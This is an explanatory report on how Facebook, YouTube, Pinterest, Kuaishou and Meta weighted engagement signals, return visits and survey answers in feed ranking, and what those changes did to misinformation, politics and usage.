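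In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which are reshared posts shown to people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. He argued that harmful posts could go viral before the company caught them. Data scientists later focused on the downstream term. Early tests suggested that reducing it for posts about politics and health would reduce false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

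The integrity team, whose job was to improve the quality and trustworthiness of content, wanted to extend the change to other topics and countries. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, proposed this to Zuckerberg and described his answer in an internal memo in April 2020. She wrote that he was open to a test, but that the company wouldn't launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

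Facebook introduced MSI to measure whether people were having worthwhile contact with each other. Two years later, the memo gave a fall in MSI as a reason to keep a feature that spread misinformation, even though the lost interactions would have included reactions to that misinformation. Zuckerberg's position would make sense if MSI reliably measured worthwhile contact, but the points didn't distinguish it from other interactions, as Facebook's own data scientists had been reporting for well over a year.

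### What publishers and parties did

Publishers lost traffic, as Mosseri had said they would. Comscore, which measures web audiences, found that traffic in the first half of 2018 fell from the previous six months by 12% at ABC News, 13% at BuzzFeed, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site known for its local forums. These are before-and-after comparisons, so some of the fall may have had other causes.

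Some publishers then worked out which posts the new system rewarded. In autumn 2018 Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that divisive posts were going viral while news videos and articles about animals or self-care struggled. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that almost all white people are guilty of saying, which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the comments criticised BuzzFeed or argued about race. Even if only half of them were long enough to count as significant, they would have earned 240,000 points before the multipliers, the same as 240,000 likes. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

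BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, so Peretti had an interest in getting the system changed, but Facebook's data scientists took him seriously. They told colleagues that their approach had had "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content". A research memo from November 2018 found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains. This is a correlation, and provocative headlines may cause both the clicks and the negative comments. Either way, publishers benefit from writing provocative headlines.

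In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that political parties in several European countries had told the company much the same about the change. The social media team of one unnamed Polish party estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from half positive and half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that they felt "trapped in an inescapable cycle of negative campaigning". Some parties said they had even shifted their policy positions to suit the platform. The researchers had heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

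The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own output, and a party that runs nasty campaigns has good reason to blame the algorithm. But the complaints came from several countries and are consistent with how the system awarded points. Constella Intelligence, a digital security firm, found that insults and threats on Spanish political Facebook pages rose by 43% over 15 months. That figure looks more objective but is less useful, because the period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would have made people angrier on any platform.

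In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) collected the public pages and groups that 1,115 US users followed, along with posts from a sample of them between 2012 and 2023. About 18% of the posts were political. Zaman and colleagues conclude that the 2018 update sharply raised that share by reducing non-political posts, not by adding political ones. They measured what the pages published, not what Facebook showed users. The shift would be consistent with lifestyle and entertainment pages giving up on Facebook after losing reach, while political pages stayed because arguments did well, but the study can't rule out every other cause.

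These changes in what publishers and parties posted also help explain Facebook's odd satisfaction results. The holdout group kept the old ranking, but its feeds still drew on the changed posts. If a Polish party's posts go from half negative to 80% negative, people in the holdout who follow it see the nastier posts too. Comparing the two groups misses this damage because it affects both equally, but asking people whether their feeds have got worse will reveal it.

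Stone, a Facebook spokesman, rejected the broader charge in a written statement: "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He added that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This fairly answers anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation as a whole, but the company's own researchers had made the narrower claim that the points rewarded angry posts and that parties and publishers had responded by producing more of them. Backstrom, the vice president of engineering in charge of News Feed ranking, came closer to conceding the researchers' point. He told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the integrity team existed to limit the harm.

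### Changing the weights

Facebook at first gave all the reaction emojis the same weight, but people used them differently in different places. A staff member wrote in December 2019 that users in Myanmar considered "haha" an insult on a post that wasn't meant to be funny. The angry reaction was a bigger problem. Data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

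By September 2020 Facebook had cut the angry reaction from 5 points to 1.5 and announced internally that the reaction would soon be worth nothing. A proposal from July that year mentions discussing with the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

In the road scheme example, cutting the weight of an angry reaction to 1.5 lowers the score from 310 to 275, and cutting it to zero lowers the score to 260. A post that draws mostly angry reactions and few comments loses much more. With 40 angry reactions and one significant comment, its score would fall from 230 to 30 at a weight of zero. After Facebook cut the weight to zero, according to the documents that Nieman Lab summarises, people saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook was unaffected. If that last finding is right, the trade-off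 the company had worried about for years did not exist, at least for this weight.

Other revisions dealt with what counted as an interaction. In 2020 Facebook planned to leave out deleted comments and single-character comments. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, indexes leaked notes that include a plan to filter engagement bait, bullying and excessive commenting out of the metric, and a debate about whether a sticker should count for less than a written comment. Another note concerns a survey that asked people about individual comments. Staff used it to evaluate changes to MSI, but it was not part of the metric.

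Facebook could also demote a post that its system judged to be bad by cutting the post's score in half, but some scores were too high for this to work. According to Nieman Lab, a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and a post cut from a billion to 500 million would still be at the top of the feed. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working." Percentage cuts had the least effect on the posts with the highest scores, which were also the ones spreading furthest.

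### Political posts since 2021

In 2021 Facebook began to treat political content differently from other content, in addition to adjusting the points. Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced tests that February in *Political Content in Feeds*, citing feedback that people didn't want politics to take over their feeds. By Facebook's count, politics made up only about 3% of what people saw. Stepanov had presented the downstream proposal to Zuckerberg the year before.

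In August 2021 Facebook said it was putting less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post, and more on how likely they were to give negative feedback. It applied the reduced emphasis on comments and shares worldwide in July 2022. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale* quotes a later Wall Street Journal report, based on internal documents, that Facebook had removed predicted comments and shares from the ranking of civic posts entirely, a bigger change than its public wording suggested. In the road scheme example, taking out the comments would cut the score from 310 to 70, or to 20 with the angry reaction at zero. The holiday photo would then rank higher, with ten times the score.

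Reports differ on how users responded to this change. Facebook said in May 2022 that people in its tests reported seeing less content that they did not find valuable. The Journal reported that users didn't like the change, that their complaints about misinformation rose, and that donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022. Social Media Today, covering the same Journal investigation, added that overall engagement did not rise as the company had hoped. Facebook and the Journal could both be right, since users may see fewer worthless posts and still miss the political ones. The fall in donations suggests that people also comment on and share things that do some good.

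In April 2023, five years after MSI, Facebook described a further move away from engagement in ranking political posts, the sort of posts on which its points had worked worst. It was moving towards survey-based signals of what people find informative, worth their time or meaningful. A 2020 test with "worth your time" predictions had tried roughly the same approach.

Political news lost much of its audience over this period. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5.2 million posts by 40 US news organisations. Reactions to these posts fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, a far bigger drop than after the 2018 change, even though publishers posted more. The drop was especially large for low-quality outlets. Reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as sports leagues, shops and restaurant chains, rose by 78%,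 so people leaving Facebook is unlikely to explain the fall. The study uses reactions as a stand-in for views, and its news pages cover much more than politics, so the figures don't isolate the effect of removing comments and shares.

In January 2025, after Trump's election, Meta announced that it would stop holding back political content. Talaga and colleagues found that reactions to news rose again, most of all for low-quality outlets, but their data ends on 13 February, about five weeks after the announcement. Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, last updated in September 2025, describes a policy of treating politics "more like other types of content" and recommending it from accounts people don't follow.

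Users can adjust how much politics they see, and the default for that setting appears to have flipped. When Facebook introduced the control in September 2024, changing the default could give a person more politics. By May 2025, turning off the default gave them less. Most people never touch such settings, so the default largely determines how much politics they see. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document in which 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, while 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default.

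It isn't clear which weights apply to political posts now. *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* calls the algorithm changes the least clear part of the January 2025 announcement and probably the most important. Meta (2026) set out its plans for the US midterm elections in February, covering advertising, voting reminders and Community Notes, the system in which users add context to misleading posts, but not how it ranks political posts. If Meta now ranks political posts the same way as other posts, predicted comments and shares presumably count again, but Meta hasn't confirmed this.

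In the latest description of the feed, Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (October 2026), the system still infers people's interests from thousands of signals, including what they like, comment on and watch. Meta also introduces a tool that lets people type what they want to see more or less of, and says recommendations respond within the same session. Someone tired of political arguments can now ask for fewer of them, but Meta doesn't say how much weight that request gets against a high predicted chance that the person will join in.

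## Signals of long-term value: return visits and intent to return

Facebook's points system helped retention at first, but within about a year staff concluded that optimising for it no longer raised the number of sessions. To catch such problems before launching a change, many firms look for a long-term value signal, something they can measure today that predicts whether people will still be coming back in several months. Most of these signals are based on what people do, such as saving a post and opening it again days later. Meta has also tried asking people whether they expect to return.

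### Why firms need an early signal

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) summarises a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities discussed this problem. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to 100,000 or more experiments a year, typically lasting three days to three months, but executives judge the business by the quarter or the year. Running every experiment for six months would use up the available traffic and delay good changes.

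Retention also responds slowly. According to the workshop, a ranking change on social media takes about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its full size exponentially, a one-week test captures about 15% of it and a two-week test about 28%. A change that will eventually bring 0.2% more daily users would show a gain of only 0.03% after a week, which most platforms could not distinguish from noise.

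The simplest early signal is the outcome itself measured sooner, such as daily active users in week one as a stand-in for month six. Participants found this surprisingly hard to beat. Netflix tested it on 200 experiments in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023). In 95% of them, a launch decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months.

Two months is a short time, though, and the exceptions matter a lot for feeds. Sigerson and colleagues report that effects seldom change sign over time, but reversals are more common for changes to content quality or relevance signals. When Microsoft once deliberately made Bing's search results worse, users put more effort into rephrasing their queries, which an engagement metric would count as a gain, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

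More elaborate signals combine several early measures to predict the later outcome. The prediction is correct only if the early measures capture a ranking change's entire long-run effect. Statisticians call this the surrogacy assumption. For example, if a new ranking makes people save more recipes but slowly bores them, a signal based on saves will miss the boredom. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) avoids the assumption by treating early measures as imperfect leading indicators. A permanent change to a ranking formula still breaks the assumption, because it keeps affecting people after the test ends.

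### Finding a signal in the logs

In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Google researchers Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) described one procedure for finding these signals. They studied 20 weeks of logs from an unnamed platform with billions of users. Of 2 million people who visited rarely at the start, only 2.3% had become frequent visitors by the end. In a longer, 40-week period, the median time to make the change was 14 weeks. The change happens too rarely and too late to train a recommender on directly, and nobody could say which of the many recommendations a person saw in that time had caused it.

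The researchers therefore looked at the first four weeks and measured how many topics people watched or read about, how often they finished an item, how often they returned to the same item, and how quickly they came back to each part of the site. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, used these measures to predict who would become a frequent visitor. Its AUC was 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. Among people who had consumed similar amounts to begin with, the AUC was between 0.57 and 0.63, so part of the model's success came from differences in how active people already were.

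Two measures kept appearing near the top of the model's list. One was the time between visits to the homepage. This is a rather unsurprising predictor of frequent visiting, since someone who comes back sooner is already visiting more often. The other was the diversity of the topics a person consumed, measured by entropy:

$$D=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of a person's recent items that belong to topic $k$. $D$ is zero if everything is about one topic and rises as the person spreads their attention over more topics. Wang and colleagues put it into a recommender that learns from rewards, like Google's satisfaction recommender described earlier, by multiplying the usual reward:

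$$R=R^{o}\times e^{\,m\,(D_{\text{after}}-D_{\text{before}})}$$

$R^o$ is the original reward, $D_{\text{before}}$ and $D_{\text{after}}$ are the person's diversity over two weeks without and with the new item, and $m$, set to 5, controls how strongly diversity counts. If eight of someone's last ten videos were about football and two were about cooking, $D$ is 0.50. A jazz video would raise it to 0.76 and multiply the reward by about 3.7, while a ninth football video would lower it to 0.47 and multiply the reward by about 0.88. The system therefore learns to assign a much higher value to the jazz video, provided the person watches it.

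The best setting for the homepage signal multiplied the reward by 11 whenever someone consumed a recommendation, then soon returned to the homepage and consumed something else substantial. In live tests against the same recommender with its original reward, both signals increased visits. The homepage signal worked mostly on people who had rarely visited, and the gain from diversity grew during the test. The paper shows the gains in charts but doesn't give their size in the text. The stated purpose is to "nudge the users toward the desired user behavior patterns", which suggests that a system that optimizes for the long term may pursue its goal by changing its users.

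### Signals that reverse when exposure is controlled

Pinterest, where people save images called Pins to personal boards, has published two successors to this work. The more recent, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026), sets three requirements for a signal. It should correlate with later return visits and not just with current activity, be observable during the session or shortly afterwards, and still predict return once the model takes the other signals into account.

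The researchers looked at people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and tried to predict who would be active on at least three days in each of the next two. About 4% were. They combined 174 measures of behaviour into about a thousand candidates and scored each in two ways, one that compared a day's activity with the user's own past activity and one that accounted for how many Pins the person had seen.

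Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody usually sees 100 Pins in a day and clicks on 4, but one day sees 300 and clicks on 9. Their clicks have more than doubled, but their click rate has fallen from 4% to 3%, so the day counts as good by the first method and poor by the second. In the real data, clicking and skimming many different categories were both positively associated with later return by the first method and negatively by the second. Saving Pins, following one Pin to related ones, and exploring several categories in depth were positively associated with return by both methods.

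The reversal is a reason to distrust any single correlation between behaviour and retention, including those that survived. People with more free time this month will save more Pins and also visit more next month, whatever the feed shows them. Pinterest's other paper, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025), found that people who reopened a saved Pin sooner were active on more days in the following month, but it also cautions that this may only be because active people reopen things sooner.

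### Confirming the signal in experiments

Correlations in logs can give badly wrong estimates of long-run effects. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service. Researchers there compared the true long-run effects of advertising with estimates from ordinary usage data. The estimates were often biased, even with many statistical controls, and sometimes had the direction of the effect wrong.

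Firms would therefore rather learn from past experiments, by checking whether the changes that raised an early signal also raised retention months later. But random assignment sometimes puts a few more keen users into the test group, which makes both the early signal and later retention look higher even if the change did nothing. Over hundreds of experiments, these accidents produce a convincing correlation between the two. The correlation remains even when analysts shuffle the labels so that there is no treatment at all.

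One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves, then compare the effect on the early signal in one half with the effect on retention in the other. The random noise in the two halves is unrelated, so only real effects correlate. But a firm needs at least as many long experiments as its signal has measures, and many firms have too few. Teams also tend to stop an experiment early when it is clearly going badly, so the long ones contain little evidence about harmful changes.

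A signal that predicted long-term value in past experiments may stop predicting it once the firm starts optimising for it. One workshop participant gave the example of a firm that finds that day-7 engagement predicts day-60 engagement and starts sending everybody a notification every seven days. Day-7 engagement rises, but there is no longer any reason to expect day-60 engagement to rise too.

In Pinterest's 2026 work, Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict when somebody would open a Pin and leave within a second without doing anything more, which usually means they didn't want it. The team gave this prediction a negative weight in the ranking formula. Overall metrics for the home feed improved, so a short test judged on those averages would have approved the change. Longer measurement showed that retention and engagement were trending downwards among less active users, and that the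 home feed was taking activity away from other parts of the app. Less active users decide on a Pin faster, so the one-second limit was penalising Pins they might have liked. The team shortened the limit to half a second for them and adjusted the weight. In a month-long test, visits with some meaningful action then rose by 0.16% and time spent by 0.35%, and the trends in daily and weekly users were positive for both less active and more active users.

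Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment. A few such experiments are enough to check a signal, but not to build one.

### Making return the objective

A platform can also skip the search for a stand-in and train its ranking on return visits. Kuaishou had done this by early 2023. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, left the app's existing predictions alone and trained a system to choose the weights in the ranking formula. Each time a user's phone requests more videos, it picks eight weights between 0 and 4, for predictions such as watch time, likes and comments, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted sums. On most platforms the weights are the same for everyone, but here they depend on the user and the moment. The goal is to minimise

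$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,i-1}\,T_i$$

where $T_i$ is the time between the end of session $i$ and the start of the next, and $\gamma$, set to 0.95, makes later gaps count slightly less. Suppose one set of weights leads to gaps of 10, 12 and 24 hours, and another leads to 4, 20 and 30. The second brings the person back sooner the first time, but its total over the three gaps is 50.1, against 43.1, so the system prefers the first. If it looked only at the next visit, it would prefer the second.

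Return times are noisy and vary a lot from person to person, so Cai and colleagues divided each actual return time by the time a separate model predicted. Coming back after 12 hours is good for someone predicted to return after 24 hours, but bad for someone predicted to return after 6. The researchers also trained separate systems for very active and less active users, so that the very active users would not dominate the learning.

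Kuaishou compared the system with its usual automated search for weights. After about 100 days, users were opening the app 0.45% more often, daily active users were up by 0.2%, and next-day retention was up by 0.053%. Daily users and retention rose slowly for 80 days and then sharply until day 100. Cai and colleagues attribute this to continued training, but they don't explain why so much of the gain came at once. The system's training goal gave equal weight to return and to a score based on immediate signals, mainly watch time and interactions, so the test can't show what optimising for return alone would do.

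This is still a standard baseline. *SaFRO*, Kuaishou's search system from March 2026, is compared offline with this and other baselines, using a simulator of next-day return built for the purpose.

### Asking people whether they will come back

Platforms that learn from return visits have to wait for them. *Retentive Relevance*, a paper for a 2026 conference by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, proposes asking people about their intent to return instead. It describes a survey shown right after a recommended video on a large, unnamed social media app. The survey asks people how likely they are "to return to [platform] to view more posts like this", with five answers from "Very unlikely" to "Very likely". It appeared at random, including after videos that people had skipped, so it avoids one of the gaps in Kuaishou's questionnaire, which only reaches people who have watched for a while.

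Between December 2024 and January 2025 the company collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. It separately ran two other surveys under the same conditions, one asking the "worth your time" question and one asking the question about matching interests that Meta uses for Reels. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for non-response. Answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" answers and 0.58 with interest answers, so the three questions overlap but are not interchangeable. Before the survey, the team interviewed eight people in the United States about what the question meant, which is a thin check for a survey in 18 countries.

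The researchers then tried to predict whether each person would come back the next day and watch more than a few videos. Their baseline model used the person's activity over the past 28 days, their activity that day, their reaction to the video, and their age group. The researchers added one survey answer at a time to this baseline.

| Model | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, users with little history | AUC, users with little history |
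|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| Matches interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. It raised accuracy from 78% to 83%, cutting the model's errors by nearly a quarter. Among users with little history, answering "Very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did. Bakhshi and colleagues describe the gains as larger for this group, which is true of AUC but not of accuracy.

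This is good evidence that the answers predict return, but the test compared different people, and a ranking formula has to choose between videos for the same person. Suppose Ana says "Very likely" after every video and comes back the next day, while Ben says "Unlikely" after every video and doesn't come back. Their answers predict return perfectly but are useless for deciding which video to show either of them. Since the question names the app, some people probably answer partly about the app and not the video. The results don't show how much of the improvement comes from this.

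Answers to the interest question did not significantly improve predictions of next-day return, yet Meta reported that Reels retention improved when it added predicted interest answers to the ranking formula. An answer that doesn't help forecast who will return may therefore still help choose videos that bring people back, and the reverse is presumably possible too.

### From the answer to the ranking

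To use the answers in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simple model to predict them for every user and video. They counted "Likely" and "Very likely" as yes and the two "unlikely" answers as no, and dropped the neutral answers because including them made the model worse. The model's inputs include the app's predictions of engagement, details of the content and signs of negative feedback. The survey answers overlap little with engagement signals, which the researchers consider an advantage because the answers add new information, but this also makes the answers harder to predict for a model that relies on engagement. The jump from 78% to 83% came from people's actual answers, while the live system has only predictions.

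The model's output $\hat p$, the predicted chance of a yes, changes a video's score at the last stage of ranking:

$$s_{\text{final}}=s_{\text{base}}+\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } \hat p>0.76\\ -\beta\,(0.38-\hat p) & \text{if } \hat p<0.38\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The paper doesn't give the strengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With invented values of 0.05 for $\alpha$ and 0.5 for $\beta$, the rule works like this:

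| Predicted chance of a yes | Change in score |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | +0.05 |
| 0.77 | +0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.39 | 0 |
| 0.37 | −0.005 |
| 0.20 | −0.09 |

Every video above 0.76 gets the same boost, while the demotion grows as the prediction falls. The researchers set the upper threshold so that 80% of the videos above it would get a yes, and the lower one so that 60% of the videos below it would get a no. Roughly two in five demoted videos are therefore ones people would have come back for, which is probably why the demotion starts so small. Leaving videos between the thresholds alone avoids reordering them based on uncertain predictions.

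Meta tested the rule in a 14-day experiment. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 ± 0.026 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 ± 0.085 |
| Like rate | +0.169 ± 0.100 |
| Communication activity | +0.052 ± 0.039 |
| Reported content | −1.36 ± 0.11 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527 ± 0.095 |
| "Not interested" taps | −2.6 ± 1.3 |
| Ratio of reports to likes | −0.825 ± 0.075 |

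The paper labels these figures as percentages in the column heading but as percentage points in the caption. They are probably relative percentages, because sessions per user is a count and can't change by percentage points. Somebody who opened the app 100 times would then open it 100.03 times. If one viewing in a thousand ends in a "not interested" tap, a fall of 2.6% leaves 0.974 taps per thousand, while a fall of 2.6 percentage points is impossible.

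The gain in sessions is therefore tiny, and its interval (0.004 to 0.056) only just excludes zero. Sessions are also the only measure of retention in the results, which don't include the next-day return that the offline model predicted. The falls in reports and negative feedback are larger and much more certain. They are a real improvement for users, but the rule may have achieved them mostly by demoting videos that people disliked, and another survey might have done that just as well.

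Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence covers only next-day return and a 14-day test, and doesn't establish any effect on longer-run value to users. An effect on daily use takes about a month to reach half its long-run size, so a two-week test can't show whether the gain in sessions would grow or fade.

### What a return visit measures

The best argument for using retention to measure benefit is that opening an app is more of a decision than letting the next video play. Cunningham and colleagues define retention as a measure of "the active choice to use the platform". In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people also come back only if their visits are worth it on balance. But return is a crude measure even in this model, since the user in the earlier example kept coming back while the gain from a session fell from 9 units to 1. Real people also open apps out of habit or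 because they get a notification.

A firm that chooses survey questions because they predict return will discard questions that measure something else. Suppose 100 people each watch a video. Sixty get something worthwhile out of it, and 45 of them come back the next day. The other 40 get nothing out of it, but 25 of them come back anyway. If the firm guesses that everybody will return, it is right 70 times out of 100. A survey that revealed exactly who benefited would not improve the forecast, because most people in both groups return and the best guess is still that everybody will. Meta also found that "worth your time" added nothing to the accuracy of its forecast. A survey that revealed exactly who would return would make the forecast perfect, so the firm would choose it. Its feed would then treat 25 people who gained nothing as successes and 15 who gained something as failures.

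The wording of Meta's question has the same weakness, because it asks people whether they expect to return rather than whether they want to. Someone who watches road rage clips every evening and regrets it can truthfully say they will return. Creators might also learn to increase stated intent to return by splitting a story into six parts.

The bigger problem with return visits as a signal may be that they miss people who benefit and don't come back. Jiang and colleagues trained Pinterest's ranking of related Pins to favour those that people would save and later reopen, and tested it on 24 million users from late April to late June 2025. Active users rose by 0.1% and total time spent by 0.39%, a success by the company's measures. Saves rose most in topics with a high predicted chance of a save and a later visit, including beauty, architecture and entertainment, but fell in those with the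 lowest, such as finance, health and quotes. Jiang and colleagues observe that people often save Pins about health, parenting and crafts but reopen them less often, and suggest that these topics require more practice in real life. Somebody who saves an exercise for back pain, learns it and does it every morning doesn't need to reopen the Pin, so a ranking trained on revisits learns to show fewer Pins like it.

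Meta could easily check how far return visits and satisfaction diverge on its own app by showing its existing "worth your time" survey to random samples of both groups in a test of the return question. If the return rule raised sessions but the ratings stayed flat or fell, the extra visits would be hard to count as a benefit. The results from the 14-day test don't include any survey answers.

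## What the changes cost in engagement

Meta's test of the return question left people opening the app very slightly more often. Other changes platforms made to show people better content lowered usage, at least at first. Firms seldom publish such losses, so the figures come from scattered sources. Cunningham and colleagues collected several from leaked Facebook documents and books about the companies. Goodrow, who ran YouTube's search and recommendations, described the 2012 switch to watch time in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). CNN (2018) reported what Zuckerberg told investors about a fall in time spent on Facebook. The blogger exde601e (2023), in *Analytics at Meta*, quotes a post by five Meta analysts about a year-long test of notifications.

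| Change | Reported by | Length of comparison | Short-run effect | Long-run effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube puts watch time ahead of views, 2012 | Business Insider | Before and after, no control group | Views −20% in a day | Visitor numbers held, watch time grew |
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos, from 2015 | Cunningham and colleagues; YouTube | About 3 months | Watch time −0.5% at 3 weeks | Watch time +0.5% over 2.5 months |
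| Facebook shows fewer viral videos, late 2017 | CNN | Not stated | Time spent −5% | Not published |
| Facebook removes quality rules for a test group | Cunningham and colleagues | 2 years | Impressions +0.4% at 1 month | Activity lower, size not given |
| Facebook strongly demotes "bad for the world" posts, 2020 | Roose and colleagues | Not stated | Sessions fell | Not published |
| Facebook demotes more such posts, but weakly, 2020 | Roose and colleagues | Not stated | No fall in sessions or time | Not published |
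| Facebook sends fewer notifications | exde601e | 1 year | Visits fell | Usage higher, size not given |
| Researchers hide toxic posts | Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | 6 weeks | Ad impressions and time fell | Not measured |

### YouTube's lost views

On 15 March 2012, YouTube changed its search and recommendations to give watch time more weight than views. Daily views fell by about 20% in one day. Goodrow recalled that "everybody was going to have a heart attack", but he was soon reassured to see in the company's data that as many people were visiting as before and watching for longer.

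The fall in views overstates the loss to viewers. In YouTube's Wimbledon example, somebody who opens four misleading videos before finding the match generates five views. If the new ranking puts the match first, the same person generates one view and is better off. The creators of the misleading videos lose out. Goodrow remembered a call from a creator who had quit his job to make such videos and could no longer pay his mortgage.

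The evidence of a long-run gain is weaker than the evidence of the drop. YouTube told Business Insider that watch time had grown by 50% a year since the change, but without a control group we can't tell how much of that growth would have happened anyway. Cunningham and colleagues write that the switch brought a long-term increase in retention, but the 2021 YouTube post they cite gives only the 20% drop, and Goodrow had earlier reported that visitor numbers stayed level.

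In 2012 the company also replaced one engagement measure with another that earned it more, since people who watch for longer see more advertisements. Meyerson wrote that some creators had already begun making their videos longer, and advised against it.

### Two accounts of the tabloid test

In 2015 YouTube noticed tabloid-style videos on people's homepages and began to demote them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an account of the result in a 2017 book by the investor Doerr, which quotes Goodrow. In that account, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in the holdout. Goodrow wrote in a 2021 post for YouTube that watch time rose 0.5% over two and a half months, and didn't mention a loss.

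The accounts are compatible if they describe one experiment at different moments. A simple model combines an immediate loss, because people see fewer videos they would have clicked on, with a gain that builds up as they find the site more worthwhile:

$$\Delta(t)=-c+g\,\big(1-2^{-t/h}\big)$$

Here $\Delta(t)$ is the change in watch time after $t$ months, $c$ is the immediate loss, $g$ is the full size of the slow gain and $h$ is the time the gain takes to reach half that size. Neither account gives a value for $h$. If it is one month, $c$ must be about 1.4% and $g$ about 2.3% to produce a loss of 0.5% at three weeks and a gain of 0.5% at two and a half months. Watch time would return to its old level in just under six weeks and end up 0.9% higher. An ordinary two-week launch test would have shown a loss of 0.7%, and the company would probably have dropped the idea.

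This reconciliation is plausible but not established. "Over the course of 2.5 months" might instead mean an average for the whole period. In that case, if watch time was down 0.5% in the first three weeks, it would have to be up about 0.9% on average over the remaining eight. The accounts could also describe separate tests, or one of them could be wrong. In both accounts, watch time was higher by the end.

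### Facebook's 50 million hours

At the end of January 2018, Zuckerberg told investors that changes to Facebook had cut the time people spent there by roughly 50 million hours a day, about 5%. The figure came with the results for the last quarter of 2017, and CNN attributes the drop to a decision to show fewer viral videos. People often mistakenly attribute it to Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI), which Facebook had announced earlier in January and which Zuckerberg had said he expected to reduce time spent. Facebook's internal accounts disagree on how MSI affected usage.

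Spread across 1.4 billion daily users, 50 million hours is just over two minutes per person per day, out of about 43. Facebook's daily users in the United States and Canada also fell for the first time, from 185 million to 184 million. Wehner, the chief financial officer, blamed the product changes and didn't expect the decline to continue. If he was right, the changes reduced the number of daily users as well as the time people spent, though the one-million drop is approximate because both totals are rounded.

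Despite the loss, revenue rose 47% from the same quarter a year earlier, to nearly $13 billion. The shares fell as much as 5% after the announcement, then rebounded. Facebook published no later figure for the effect of showing fewer viral videos, so it is unclear whether the lost hours came back.

### Quality rules and notifications

Facebook's test of removing quality rules, discussed earlier as a warning about one-month tests, is also the best evidence for a delayed benefit, because a random comparison group stayed in place for two years. Removing the rules raised impressions (posts seen) by about 0.4% after a month, but by the end of the second year it had led to a loss of unknown size. The two-year result comes from a 2023 book by Horwitz, the Wall Street Journal reporter. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the biggest impact came from switching off two rules, one that demoted clickbait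 and one that demoted "adsfarm" content, presumably from sites that exist mainly to carry advertisements.

Facebook's notification test is the closest to survey-based ranking. The company sent some users only the few notifications it considered most relevant, such as those it predicted would get five out of five in a survey. Visits fell at first, but the analysts suspected that more satisfied people would eventually use Facebook more, so they kept the experiment going for a year. Usage gradually recovered and by the end was higher than in the comparison group. The analysts attributed this to people opening the app on their own once it interrupted them less.

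The post that exde601e quotes gives the direction of the effects but not their size, and the analysts wrote it to persuade data scientists elsewhere to copy them. Notifications, unlike feeds, interrupt people who are doing something else, so cutting a bad notification has an obvious benefit, while moving a bad post from third place to ninth in a feed may not.

Instagram later found ways to send fewer notifications without waiting a year. Meta (2022) described replacing a model that predicted clicks with one that estimated the effect of sending each notification. Someone who opens Instagram every morning will often click on a morning notification but would have come anyway, so sending it achieves nothing. Instagram used the new model to choose the people and notifications for which sending made the most difference. It sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement.

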